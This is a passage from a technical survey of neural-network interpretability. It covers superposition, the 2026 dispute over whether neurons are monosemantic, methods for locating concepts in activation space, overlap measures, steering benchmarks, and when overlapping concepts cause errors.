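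This theorem assumes that the activation is exactly the sum of its features. Real activations also contain a remainder that the features don't account for, which acts as noise, so the method has to accept every list that comes close to the observed activation. If A's activation in the pentagon is turned slightly towards B, that could be noise or a trace of B. The recovered strengths are therefore only approximate, and features weaker than the noise are lost. Both problems are worse when the space is nearly full, because more combinations lie close together.

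Even without noise, a layer of a network takes dot products rather than searching through lists of strengths. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how many dimensions a network needs if a single dot product must read each feature to within an error ε. They proved that a constant times k² log m dimensions is enough, and that the number needed cannot be much lower.

Suppose m features have random directions, and the cosine between any two lies between −μ and μ. If k features are active with strengths of at most 1, they add at most kμ to the reading of any other feature, so setting μ to ε/k keeps this error within ε. Keeping m random directions that close to right angles takes (log m)/μ² dimensions, up to a constant factor, so k² (log m)/ε² dimensions are enough, up to the same factor.

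Doubling the number of active features, k, therefore roughly quadruples the number of dimensions a network needs, whereas it would only roughly double it under the search method. If k stays fixed, doubling the dimensions roughly squares the number of features that fit.

A bias and a ReLU barely improve on this limit, because neither can change the order of the readings. In the pentagon, the reading for A is 0.19 when A and C are present and 0.31 when only B is present, so no threshold can separate inputs with A from inputs without it.

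For example, with 4,096 dimensions, a million features and an allowed error of one half, the bound guarantees that the random construction gives a correct reading for every combination of up to four active features. The limit is this low because it covers the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. For 100 active features chosen at random, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the typical interference is √100 × 1/64, or about 0.16. The space would therefore work well on most inputs with 100 active features but fail on a few unlucky combinations.

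In that construction, every pair among the million directions has a cosine below 0.125. So lack of room doesn't force a model of this size to give two concepts a cosine of 0.3 or 0.6. Training may not produce such an even arrangement, and it may crowd rare or unimportant features together. Still, the large overlaps in real models look more like the result of sharing.

### Overlap as shared structure

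A 2023 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread distinguishes superposition from *composition*, in which a network describes an object by combining reusable parts. Suppose "red", "circle" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length one. A red circle is then red + circle and a red square is red + square, and the cosine between them is 0.5 because they share "red". According to the note, composition and superposition generalise in very different ways. If a later layer learns from red circles that red things are hot, it will immediately apply this to red squares. If "red" also overlapped with "Tuesday" because the network lacked room to keep them perpendicular, the layer would treat Tuesdays as slightly hot too.

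The overlap between "red circle" and "red square" may or may not be interference, depending on what counts as a feature. If "red" is a feature and "red circle" is a combination of features, the two combinations overlap because they share "red". *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proposes deciding such cases by weighing the total number of features against the number needed to describe any one input. If a set of features can describe every input using at most K of them, and the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then any other set that balances the two numbers efficiently must use at least 2K features for some input.

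The pentagon shows the trade-off between using fewer directions and needing fewer numbers to describe each input. With its five directions, any input that has one active feature can be described by a single number. Three directions spaced 120 degrees apart could describe the same activations, also using only positive amounts, but most activations would take two numbers. A person's concept, such as "stop sign", may well be a combination by this standard, in which case some of its overlaps with other concepts are just shared parts.

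The overlaps that Kozlowski and Boutyline measured in language models followed human ratings, as we would expect if concepts overlap because they share meaning. But crowding could also produce this pattern, because the toy network puts features that occur together side by side when it has too little room. A better test is to give the network more room, which should shrink the overlaps that come from crowding but not those that come from meaning.

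Comparing Kozlowski and Boutyline's two models provides a rough version of this test. Concept directions overlapped less in the larger model, but still far more than perpendicular directions would. The two models differ in more than size, so this result is only suggestive.

### The dispute over neurons

Researchers adopted the idea of superposition largely to explain *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. A famous example in an image model responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The LessWrong forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two. Two features at right angles in a two-neuron layer involve no superposition, but both neurons respond to both features if the features' directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

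In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of that evidence. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah traced a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and concluded that the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for this kind of storage.

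Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural features. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new version. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things. This is close to the test that would separate the two explanations, and the result favours sharing. It does not entirely contradict the toy model, though, because that model also merges features that occur together when it has too little room to keep them apart.

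For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is an audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate *poles*. Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's original function broadens during training. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original sequence.

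The 90 per cent figure is approximate, as Cammarata acknowledges. It depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference, but the definition of a single job matters too.

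*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had already presented neurons as usable units. It reported that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoder features do.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give firmer numbers in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They also traced what drives each neuron and what its output affects. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that far outweighed the others.

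Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from the description undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. The simulation result is more impressive, because telling a neuron's passages from random text is a fairly easy test. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

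In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on questions about both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely (the tool is called John the Ripper). In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Much apparent polysemanticity may therefore disappear when neurons are judged by their outputs instead of their inputs.

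### Objections from larger models

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity result holds beyond one model. The study covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each, it measured how many neurons the model must keep on every token to hold the rise in prediction error to the same 2.9 per cent.

Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number rose about sixfold in the Qwen3 family, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite.

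The study also casts doubt on how typical the Goodfire model is. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, compared with 7.8 per cent of the neurons in the chosen experts. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

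The study did not test whether most neurons have a single function, so its results don't contradict that claim. A large model could use 286,000 neurons on a token because it represents more about that token, with each neuron serving one clear function. But the rising number of neurons used per token weakens the suggestion that a short list of neurons will explain a large model's output. It may also increase interference, which tends to grow with the number of things active at once.

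### Neurons and the residual stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained model near full capacity to use superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. This division fits most of these findings. She argues that superposition in both places would create too much noise, that the stream needs compression much more, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than it saved. She also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into parts and finds fewer active MLP parts than neurons.

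The argument about noise is plausible but hard to settle from toy models. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute absolute values in superposition, so such computation is possible. Another well-known example, a toy network that appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, now looks doubtful. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs, and the advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

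The case for crowding in the stream is stronger because it follows from the architecture. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron's contribution to the stream as its activation times one fixed vector. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so 458,752 such vectors share a stream of 4,096 dimensions, and at most 4,096 of them can be at right angles to one another. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, which suggests that the layers use a common space.

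The 2026 claims about clean neurons don't address this crowding. Cammarata's 90 per cent figure, the sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues, and inneratom-ai's counts all concern individual MLP neurons, while Shone and Dunlap's 1 per cent figure concerns what a single neuron adds to the stream. None of these results measures the angles between the vectors that different neurons add. Even if every neuron represented exactly one concept, those concepts would still overlap in the stream.

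*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) makes the same point about features in general. Even if researchers had a perfect list of a model's features, the model would still write and read them through a space with too few dimensions to keep them all separate. This creates accidental connections, in which one feature's output affects a part of the model meant to read another. Many of these connections may never matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they joined were never active together.

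Overlap in the stream can come from crowding, which mostly produces small cosines, or from shared meaning, which can produce large ones. Garg and colleagues describe a third possibility, in which the same long vector is added to a set of nearly perpendicular vectors of length one. If the added vector has length three, every pair of the resulting concept vectors has a cosine of about 0.9. With enough dimensions, later layers can still read each concept accurately, provided that the vectors they use to read concepts are nearly perpendicular to the added vector. This arrangement is impossible if the concept vectors and the vectors used to read them must all have lengths close to one.

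## How are concept regions and their overlaps measured?

An overlap score depends on both the model and the method researchers use to locate the two concepts. In an example below, the cosine between "red" and "blue" is either 0.9 or 0 for the same eight activations, depending on the method. For every method, researchers choose a layer, run inputs through the network and record the activations. They then fit a vector, a curved boundary, a subspace or thousands of small regions to those points. Some methods also need people to label the inputs first.

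### Vectors from labelled examples

Kim and colleagues introduced *concept activation vectors* in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find one for "stripes", researchers train a linear probe on activations for images with and without stripes. The probe classifies an image as striped when w · h + b is positive, where h is the image's activation vector, w holds the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The concept activation vector is w, which is perpendicular to the probe's flat decision boundary. Kim and colleagues tested whether moving an image's activations slightly along w would raise the network's score for a class such as "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which it would.

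Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Concept Activation Regions* that a network has no particular reason to separate a concept with a flat boundary if the concept was not among its training labels. Suppose a network puts tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from any other, but no straight line separates the striped animals, tigers and zebras, from lions and cows. A linear probe for stripes still returns a vector, but it has little to do with stripes.

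The centroid method does without a boundary. It averages the activations of inputs that show the concept, subtracts the overall average and scales the result to length one:

v = (μ_concept − μ_all) / |μ_concept − μ_all|

With the four animals, both averages are (0, 0), so this method finds no vector. A more common problem is a poor choice of examples. If most of the red things in the images are tomatoes, the vector for "red" will also contain whatever else tomatoes have in common. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* by using synthetic images of a single coloured shape in varying positions.

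*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) uses only the border between two concepts. It finds pairs of activations, one from each concept, that mark the border, and scales the difference vector between each pair to length one. It then looks for the vector with the highest cosine similarities to these difference vectors. If the border curves, the difference vectors point in different directions and no single vector fits them well. Finding the pairs also takes extra computation.

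Walker tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using one vector for each change from one digit to another. In almost all cases, the boundary vector raised the target digit's score more than the corresponding concept activation vector did. Walker also checked whether the vector from 1 to 2 plus the vector from 2 to 3 resembles the vector from 1 to 3. Boundary vectors passed this test more often than concept activation vectors, but the test is weak because plain differences between centroids always pass it. The middle centroid cancels out when the two differences are added.

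### Regions with curved boundaries

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a curved one. They measure closeness with a kernel, a function that is large for two nearby activations and small for distant ones. For any point in activation space, they take its average closeness to the examples that show the concept and subtract its average closeness to those that don't. The *concept activation region* is roughly where this difference is positive. In practice they fit a support vector classifier, which draws such a boundary using only some of the examples. For stripes, the region could consist of one patch around the tigers and another around the zebras. Such a region isn't convex, so it wouldn't count as a natural property in Gärdenfors's scheme.

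They tested this on networks that classify digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 examples of each concept and 200 without it. On the digits, larger sets gave no improvement. For each class and concept, they computed the share of the class's activations that fell inside the concept's region, then compared it with the share of examples that people had labelled as showing the concept. The correlations were 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV scores. The comparison favours regions because a TCAV score measures whether a concept affects the prediction, not how often the concept is present.

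A curved boundary can also overfit the training sample. One kernel classified every training example of the digit concepts correctly but did worse than another on new examples. And a region has no single steering direction, because the direction towards its interior changes from point to point.

### Subspaces and dictionaries

Researchers use singular value decomposition (SVD) to describe a concept with several directions. They stack the activations as rows of a matrix, usually subtract a mean from every row, and compute the decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. The first k directions span the concept's subspace.

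Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* that some of the directions along which sentences about a concept vary most may reflect topic or wording rather than the concept. They use *conceptors*, which keep part of every direction instead of keeping k directions whole and discarding the rest. The fraction kept is r / (r + λ), where r is the variance along the direction and λ is a constant the researcher sets. If λ is 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90 per cent of its strength and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20 per cent.

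A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from unlabelled activations, so researchers still have to find the ones that belong to a given concept. *MAxBench*, a 2026 benchmark, runs labelled activations through the autoencoder, measures how well each feature's activity matches the labels, and takes the decoder vectors of the k best features. The weakness is that one concept may be spread over many features, and the autoencoder doesn't record which of them belong together.

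### Regions without labels

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into regions instead. Their *mixture of factor analyzers* treats the activations as many overlapping clouds. Each cloud k has a centre μₖ and a few local directions, the columns of a matrix Wₖ, along which its points mostly vary. An activation in that cloud is

h ≈ μₖ + Wₖ z

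where z lists the activation's coordinates along the local directions. Shafran and colleagues trained these mixtures on 100 million activations each from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000 to 32,000 clouds and ten local directions per cloud. A standard clustering algorithm, K-means, supplied the starting centres. Training then adjusted the centres and directions to make the recorded activations as probable as possible. For a new activation, the mixture gives the probability that it came from each cloud.

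Some of the resulting regions were narrow, such as one that contained the word "National" in different contexts. Its local directions separated sports leagues from committees and congresses. Other regions covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Emotion was too broad for one region and took up several neighbouring ones, so a researcher who picks only one will miss part of the concept. Shafran and colleagues checked 670 regions and found that 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

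They also compared how much of an activation each method explains in terms that people can understand. Measured by vector length, the share was 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for sparse autoencoders. The two figures come from different tests. People judged the mixture's local part by looking at an activation's nearest neighbours, whereas a language model judged the autoencoder's features against existing short descriptions. The sample was only 50 activations per method.

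An intervention benchmark gives better evidence by scoring whether changing the part of an activation that holds one piece of information, such as a place's continent, changes the model's answer accordingly. On continents, the mixture scored 85.7 per cent in Gemma and the autoencoder 71.7. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the scores were 80.2 and 64.9. Using only the mixture's centres made no difference for continents but cut the multiple-choice score to 39. The continent therefore seems to depend on which region an activation is in, while the answer's position seems to depend on where the activation lies within its region.

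### Separate directions for writing and reading

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, find two directions for each concept in a vision network. They start from a simple model of the activation for one patch of an image:

h = α s + β d

Here s is the direction in which the concept is written, α is how strongly the concept is present, and d is a distractor, which varies for unrelated reasons. A vector w recovers α correctly only if w · d = 0 and w · s = 1. In the earlier two-dimensional example, A lies along (1, 0) and B along (0.6, 0.8). If B is the distractor, the correct w for A is (1, −0.75), which is 37 degrees away from A's direction.

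With a reader in hand, a formula recovers the writing direction:

s ≈ cov(h, w · h) / var(w · h)

The formula measures how much each coordinate of the activation changes when the reading changes. If the concept and the distractor vary independently, the distractor's contribution averages out. If they are correlated and the reader is otherwise perfect, the formula gives s + (cov(α, β) / var(α)) d. For example, when boats nearly always appear with water, the writing direction for "boat" will include some water. The centroid method has the same problem.

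Doumanoglou and colleagues learn the readers from unlabelled images. Training favours readers that assign each patch to only a few concepts, with a clear yes or no, and penalises those that respond to almost everything or almost nothing. It also favours readers whose uncertain cases coincide with uncertain class predictions, which ties the concepts to what the later layers do. Labelled images then help name the concepts. On synthetic data the method recovered the true pairs of directions, and in real networks its concepts were often much easier to interpret than those from two older methods of factoring activations.

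### Four measures of overlap

The simplest score is the cosine between two concept vectors, but the result depends on which vectors are used. In the example, the writing directions of A and B have a cosine of 0.6, while their correct readers, (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), have a cosine of −0.6. Two studies of the same model could therefore report overlaps of opposite sign if one used centroids and the other used probes. Neither cosine measures interference, which is zero when these readers are used.

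The *coherence* of a set of vectors is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. Low coherence limits the interference that any combination of features can cause, and Garg and colleagues used it this way in their random construction. But a single pair determines the score, so a dictionary with two near-copies of one feature, or with nearly opposite directions for the two ends of a scale, has a coherence close to 1 however well it separates everything else. Coherence also tends to rise as the set grows, so a fair comparison needs a baseline set of the same size.

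Subspaces need several angles. One first finds the two directions, one in each subspace, that lie closest together, then the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on. The angles within these pairs are the *principal angles*. In practice, researchers put k perpendicular unit vectors for each subspace into the columns of matrices U and V. The singular values of UᵀV are then the cosines of the angles, and the usual overlap score is the mean of their squares:

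overlap = (1/k) Σ cos² θᵢ

The score is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. It also equals the average share of one concept's squared length that is lost when the other concept's subspace is removed, an interpretation Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues use. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports overlaps between ten-dimensional subspaces of about 0.19 for sentiment and political leaning and 0.34 for sentiment and depression. Deleting the sentiment directions would therefore remove about a fifth of the political leaning subspace and a third of the depression subspace.

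Some researchers average the cosines without squaring them, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does. The result is not comparable to a mean squared cosine. For random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the mean cosine is about 0.05, while the mean squared cosine is 0.004.

*Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of text-to-image models, notes that the chance level for the squared version is k/d for k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. This level is very easy to exceed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fitted four-dimensional subspaces for a model's persona separately in medicine, code, finance and sports. Their average overlap was 0.513, about 657 times the chance level of 4/5,120. But subspaces built the same way for writing style had an overlap of 0.801, and those for topic 0.455. Such controls are far more informative than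 a comparison with random subspaces.

Crabbé and van der Schaar measure the overlap between two regions by counting test inputs. They divide the number that fall in both regions by the number that fall in at least one. If 50 inputs fall in one region, 40 in the other and 30 in both, the overlap is 30/60, or 0.5. This works for regions of any shape, but the result depends on the test inputs. A set with no red circles, for example, will show no overlap between "red" and "circle". The score also doesn't show whether one region lies inside the other. If 20 of 100 animals are mammals and the regions match the concepts perfectly, the score for "mammal" and "animal" is only 0.2, even though every mammal is in the animal region. Reporting the share of mammals in the animal region (100%) and the share of animals in the mammal region (20%) separately would show this.

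### From raw activations to a score

Suppose a layer has three dimensions and researchers record two images of each of four colours.

| Colour | Raw activations | Average | Average minus overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (8, 3, 1), (10, 3, −1) | (9, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Green | (10, −3, 1), (8, −3, −1) | (9, −3, 0) | (0, −3, 0) |
| Blue | (8, 1, 3), (10, −1, 3) | (9, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Yellow | (10, 1, −3), (8, −1, −3) | (9, 0, −3) | (0, 0, −3) |

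The overall mean is (9, 0, 0). After subtracting it, red and blue have a cosine of 0, and red and green have a cosine of −1. Without the subtraction, the cosine of red and blue is 81/90, or 0.9, and that of red and green is 72/90, or 0.8. The four colours are well separated in the layer, but they look almost identical by this measure because every vector contains the same 9. The long added vector that Garg and colleagues describe has the same effect. This shared component need not cause interference, because it adds the same amount to a reading for every input, and a bias can cancel that amount.

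Subtracting the mean also makes the cosines depend on which concepts the researchers recorded. If they had recorded only red and blue, the overall mean would lie halfway between them, and the two vectors would have a cosine of −1 after the subtraction. For n equally common concepts whose vectors have equal lengths after the subtraction, the average cosine between pairs is always −1/(n − 1), which is −0.2 for six colours. Overlap scores are therefore comparable only when the researchers subtracted the mean of a similar set of inputs.

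Researchers who use subspaces must also choose which mean to subtract. In the example, keeping only the leading direction for each colour gives three different answers, depending on that choice.

| Mean subtracted | Direction for red | Direction for blue | Overlap (squared cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.95, 0.31, −0.01) | (0.95, −0.01, 0.31) | 0.80 |
| Overall mean | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
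| Each colour's own mean | (0.71, 0, −0.71) | (0.71, −0.71, 0) | 0.25 |

The last row compares the variation among red images with the variation among blue images, which may be useful but leaves out what makes them red or blue. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) subtracts means so that its directions describe variation rather than an offset.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested on real activations how much the choice of mean matters. They fitted 20 directions to positive reviews and measured how much of the difference between positive and negative reviews from a new domain those directions captured. In Gemma-2-2B, the directions captured 52 per cent when the researchers subtracted the positive reviews' own mean and 78 per cent when they subtracted a mean shared with the negative reviews. When the researchers fitted the directions to positive and negative reviews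 together, the directions captured about 75 per cent with either mean.

### Does the model use the vector?

A probe can classify well with a direction that the network never uses, because training favours reliable differences over large ones. Suppose two groups of activations differ by (1, 0.1) on average, and that within each group the variance is 1 along the first coordinate and 0.001 along the second. The best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, so its vector is proportional to (1, 100). This vector points almost entirely along the second coordinate, where the difference between the groups is smaller but more reliable. If the later layers depend mainly on the first coordinate, adding this vector to an activation will hardly affect the output. The centroid method would give a vector proportional to (1, 0.1), which is much closer to the direction those layers use.

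Savietto and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector by steering three vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They made vectors for six colours from synthetic images and then tried them on 60 photographs. For each photograph, they replaced the true colour A with each of the other five colours in turn, which gave 300 trials per method and model. At every image token, they changed the activation to

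h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B

This removes the component along A and adds the same amount along B. A trial succeeded if the model then output colour B. The researchers tested raw probes and centroids, as well as probe vectors after principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the few directions along which the vectors vary most.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
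|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Probe after PCA | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Centroid | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The centroid colour vectors worked on photographs with natural lighting, even though each came from a single shade on synthetic shapes. For Qwen and Gemma, the raw probes did not find the direction the model uses for colour. Savietto and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that separate the training images but don't match the model's own structure.

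However, the gap between probes and centroids may come partly from the training images, since the probes were trained on scenes with several objects and the centroids were computed from images with one. The steering formula also moves an activation very little along a probe vector that is nearly perpendicular to it, and has no adjustable strength to compensate. A stronger push might have worked better. Probes don't always fail, as the InternVL results show.

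Savietto and colleagues also steered combinations such as "red square". This test was stricter because the model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and leave a third unaffected. Raw probes succeeded in at most 2 per cent of trials. Centroids succeeded in 78.1 per cent for Qwen, 75.3 per cent for Gemma and 35.9 per cent for InternVL. For InternVL, probes after PCA did better, at 46.8 per cent. A method that works for colours in one model may therefore not work as well for combinations, so each set of vectors should be tested separately before anyone interprets the angles between them.

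### Comparing ten methods

*MAxBench* extends the steering test to concepts with many values. Its six concepts are animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For each value, such as "lion", a language model wrote 100 sentences ending with that word, and the researchers recorded the activation just before that word. Ten methods turned these activations into a direction, a subspace, a region or a curve. To test whether the result covers the concept, the researchers fitted it without some values, or without whole categories such as reptiles.

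They tested each result by drawing 30 random points from it for each of five unrelated prompts. For each point s, they moved the model's activation h part of the way to s, to (1 − α)h + αs, and generated text. A second language model rated how clearly the text expressed the concept, how fluent it was and how well it followed the prompt. A fourth score measured variety, so a method that produced only text about lions would score badly on "animals". The final score is the harmonic mean of the four, from 0 to 2, so a single low score reduces it sharply.

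| Method | 1B Gemma 3 | 27B Gemma 3 | 8B Llama 3.1 | 4B Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace from differences between averages | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Factor analysis | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| PCA | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Probe with few directions | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Linear probe | 1.54 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| One region from a mixture | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
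| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Single difference between averages | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for steering) | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The top five methods all produce a subspace centred on the concept's average activation. When the researchers moved these subspaces to pass through the origin, the scores fell in all four models. In the smallest model, even random points around the average, with no preferred direction, scored 1.39. In the other three, they scored at most 0.63, so the directions matter too in those models.

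Probes do almost as well as averages in *MAxBench* but failed badly for Savietto and colleagues, partly because the *MAxBench* probe only supplies directions around a centre that comes from an average. The differences among the top five methods are small compared with the variation between concepts and held-out sets, so their exact order means little. The single directions may look worse than they are, because researchers normally add them to an activation, whereas *MAxBench* moved activations towards points along them after finding that addition made the text less varied.

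Shafran and colleagues found that the mixture's centres steered better than autoencoder features in most settings, but its results are erratic. One likely reason is that the benchmark uses only one of 9,000 regions for each concept, while a concept like "animals" probably covers many. In the three larger models, asking for the concept worked best overall. The geometric methods can still be useful for measuring overlap, because a prompt provides no vector or region to measure.

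The tenth method draws a smooth curve through the averages for each value of an ordered concept, and the researchers tested it mainly on days of the week. With all seven days available, it scored 1.93 in Gemma-3-27B, higher than any other method, but in Llama the subspaces scored higher. A good score does not show that points on the curve between days have a meaning of their own, because the score only requires the text to mention days and vary which ones. A point between Monday and Tuesday can therefore score well by producing either day.

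## When does an overlap become a conflict?

Two concepts can overlap strongly without causing any error. The regions for "animal" and "mammal" overlap because every mammal is an animal, and Monday's direction resembles Tuesday's because the days are consecutive. An overlap becomes a conflict only when it causes an error, and there are at least four kinds of error it can cause.

| Conflict | What goes wrong | Test |
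|---|---|---|
| Interference | Other active concepts distort the reading of a concept enough to cause a wrong answer | Compare error rates for combinations with large and small overlaps |
| Contradictory relations | A concept missing from a list makes the relations between the listed concepts inconsistent | Compare the signs of three similarities |
| Contradictory readings | The network's readings break a rule that holds in the world | Search for an input that breaks the rule |
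| Entanglement | Changing one concept damages others that should stay the same | Edit one concept and measure the others |

### Exclusion is not a conflict

"Red" and "green" exclude each other, while "red" and "cube" combine freely. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) measured both relationships in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers used the centroid method to find a vector for each colour and shape from images of single objects in three colours and three shapes.

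The cosine between any two colours was close to −0.5. Cosines between a colour and a shape ranged from −0.15 to 0.19. Cosines between two shapes varied more than those between two colours, with −0.68 for sphere and cube but −0.13 for cube and cylinder.

Stein and colleagues also proved a theorem about this pattern. It assumes several attributes, such as colour and shape, and a random high-dimensional vector for each combination of their values, such as "red cube". The vector for "red" is the average of all red combinations minus the average of all combinations. In this setting, the vectors for values of different attributes are almost always close to perpendicular, but those for at least two values of the same attribute are not.

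The negative cosines between values of the same attribute come from subtracting the overall average, which makes the colour vectors sum to zero. Any three vectors of equal length that sum to zero have an average cosine of −0.5, almost the value measured for the colours. The negative cosines would therefore appear whatever the model had learned.

Stein and colleagues don't prove their claim that the two properties are necessary for concepts to combine by addition. Their proof starts from random vectors and never uses the assumption that "red" and "cube" add up to "red cube". Their experiments do show that forcing every concept to be at right angles to every other, as PCA does, makes the concept vectors less accurate. On the coloured shapes, PCA's vectors had an average cosine of 0.61 with the centroid vectors, compared with 0.99 for a method that finds a separate subspace for each attribute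 and allows any angle within it.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives a better reason to expect right angles between concepts that combine freely. Its theorem is about linear probes trained on only some combinations of concept values. These probes must classify every combination correctly, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. When each concept has two values, this is possible only if every activation is a sum of one vector per concept, and the step between one concept's two values is at right angles to the step between any other concept's.

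A small example shows how other angles cause errors. Suppose that changing blue to red adds (1, 0) to an activation, and changing a circle to a square adds (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that we train a colour probe on the first three objects below. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Here, that boundary classifies an object as red if its first coordinate exceeds 1.1.

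| Object | Activation | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle (training) | (0, 0) | Blue |
| Blue square (training) | (0.6, 0.8) | Blue |
| Red square (training) | (1.6, 0.8) | Red |
| Red circle (new) | (1, 0) | Blue |

The probe misclassifies the red circle because being square contributed to its reading of "red" during training. If the square step were (0, 1), the boundary would lie at 0.5 and the probe would classify all four objects correctly.

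Uselis and colleagues tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, with an average similarity of 0.09 to 0.12. The average was 0.32 in an untrained network, so chance does not explain the result. Describing each representation as a sum of one vector per concept accounted for only about 40 to 60 per cent of the variance they examined. Models that fitted this description better also did better on unseen combinations of concepts. However, a model can still generalise well if it meets the theorem's strict requirements only approximately.

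### Relations that cannot all hold

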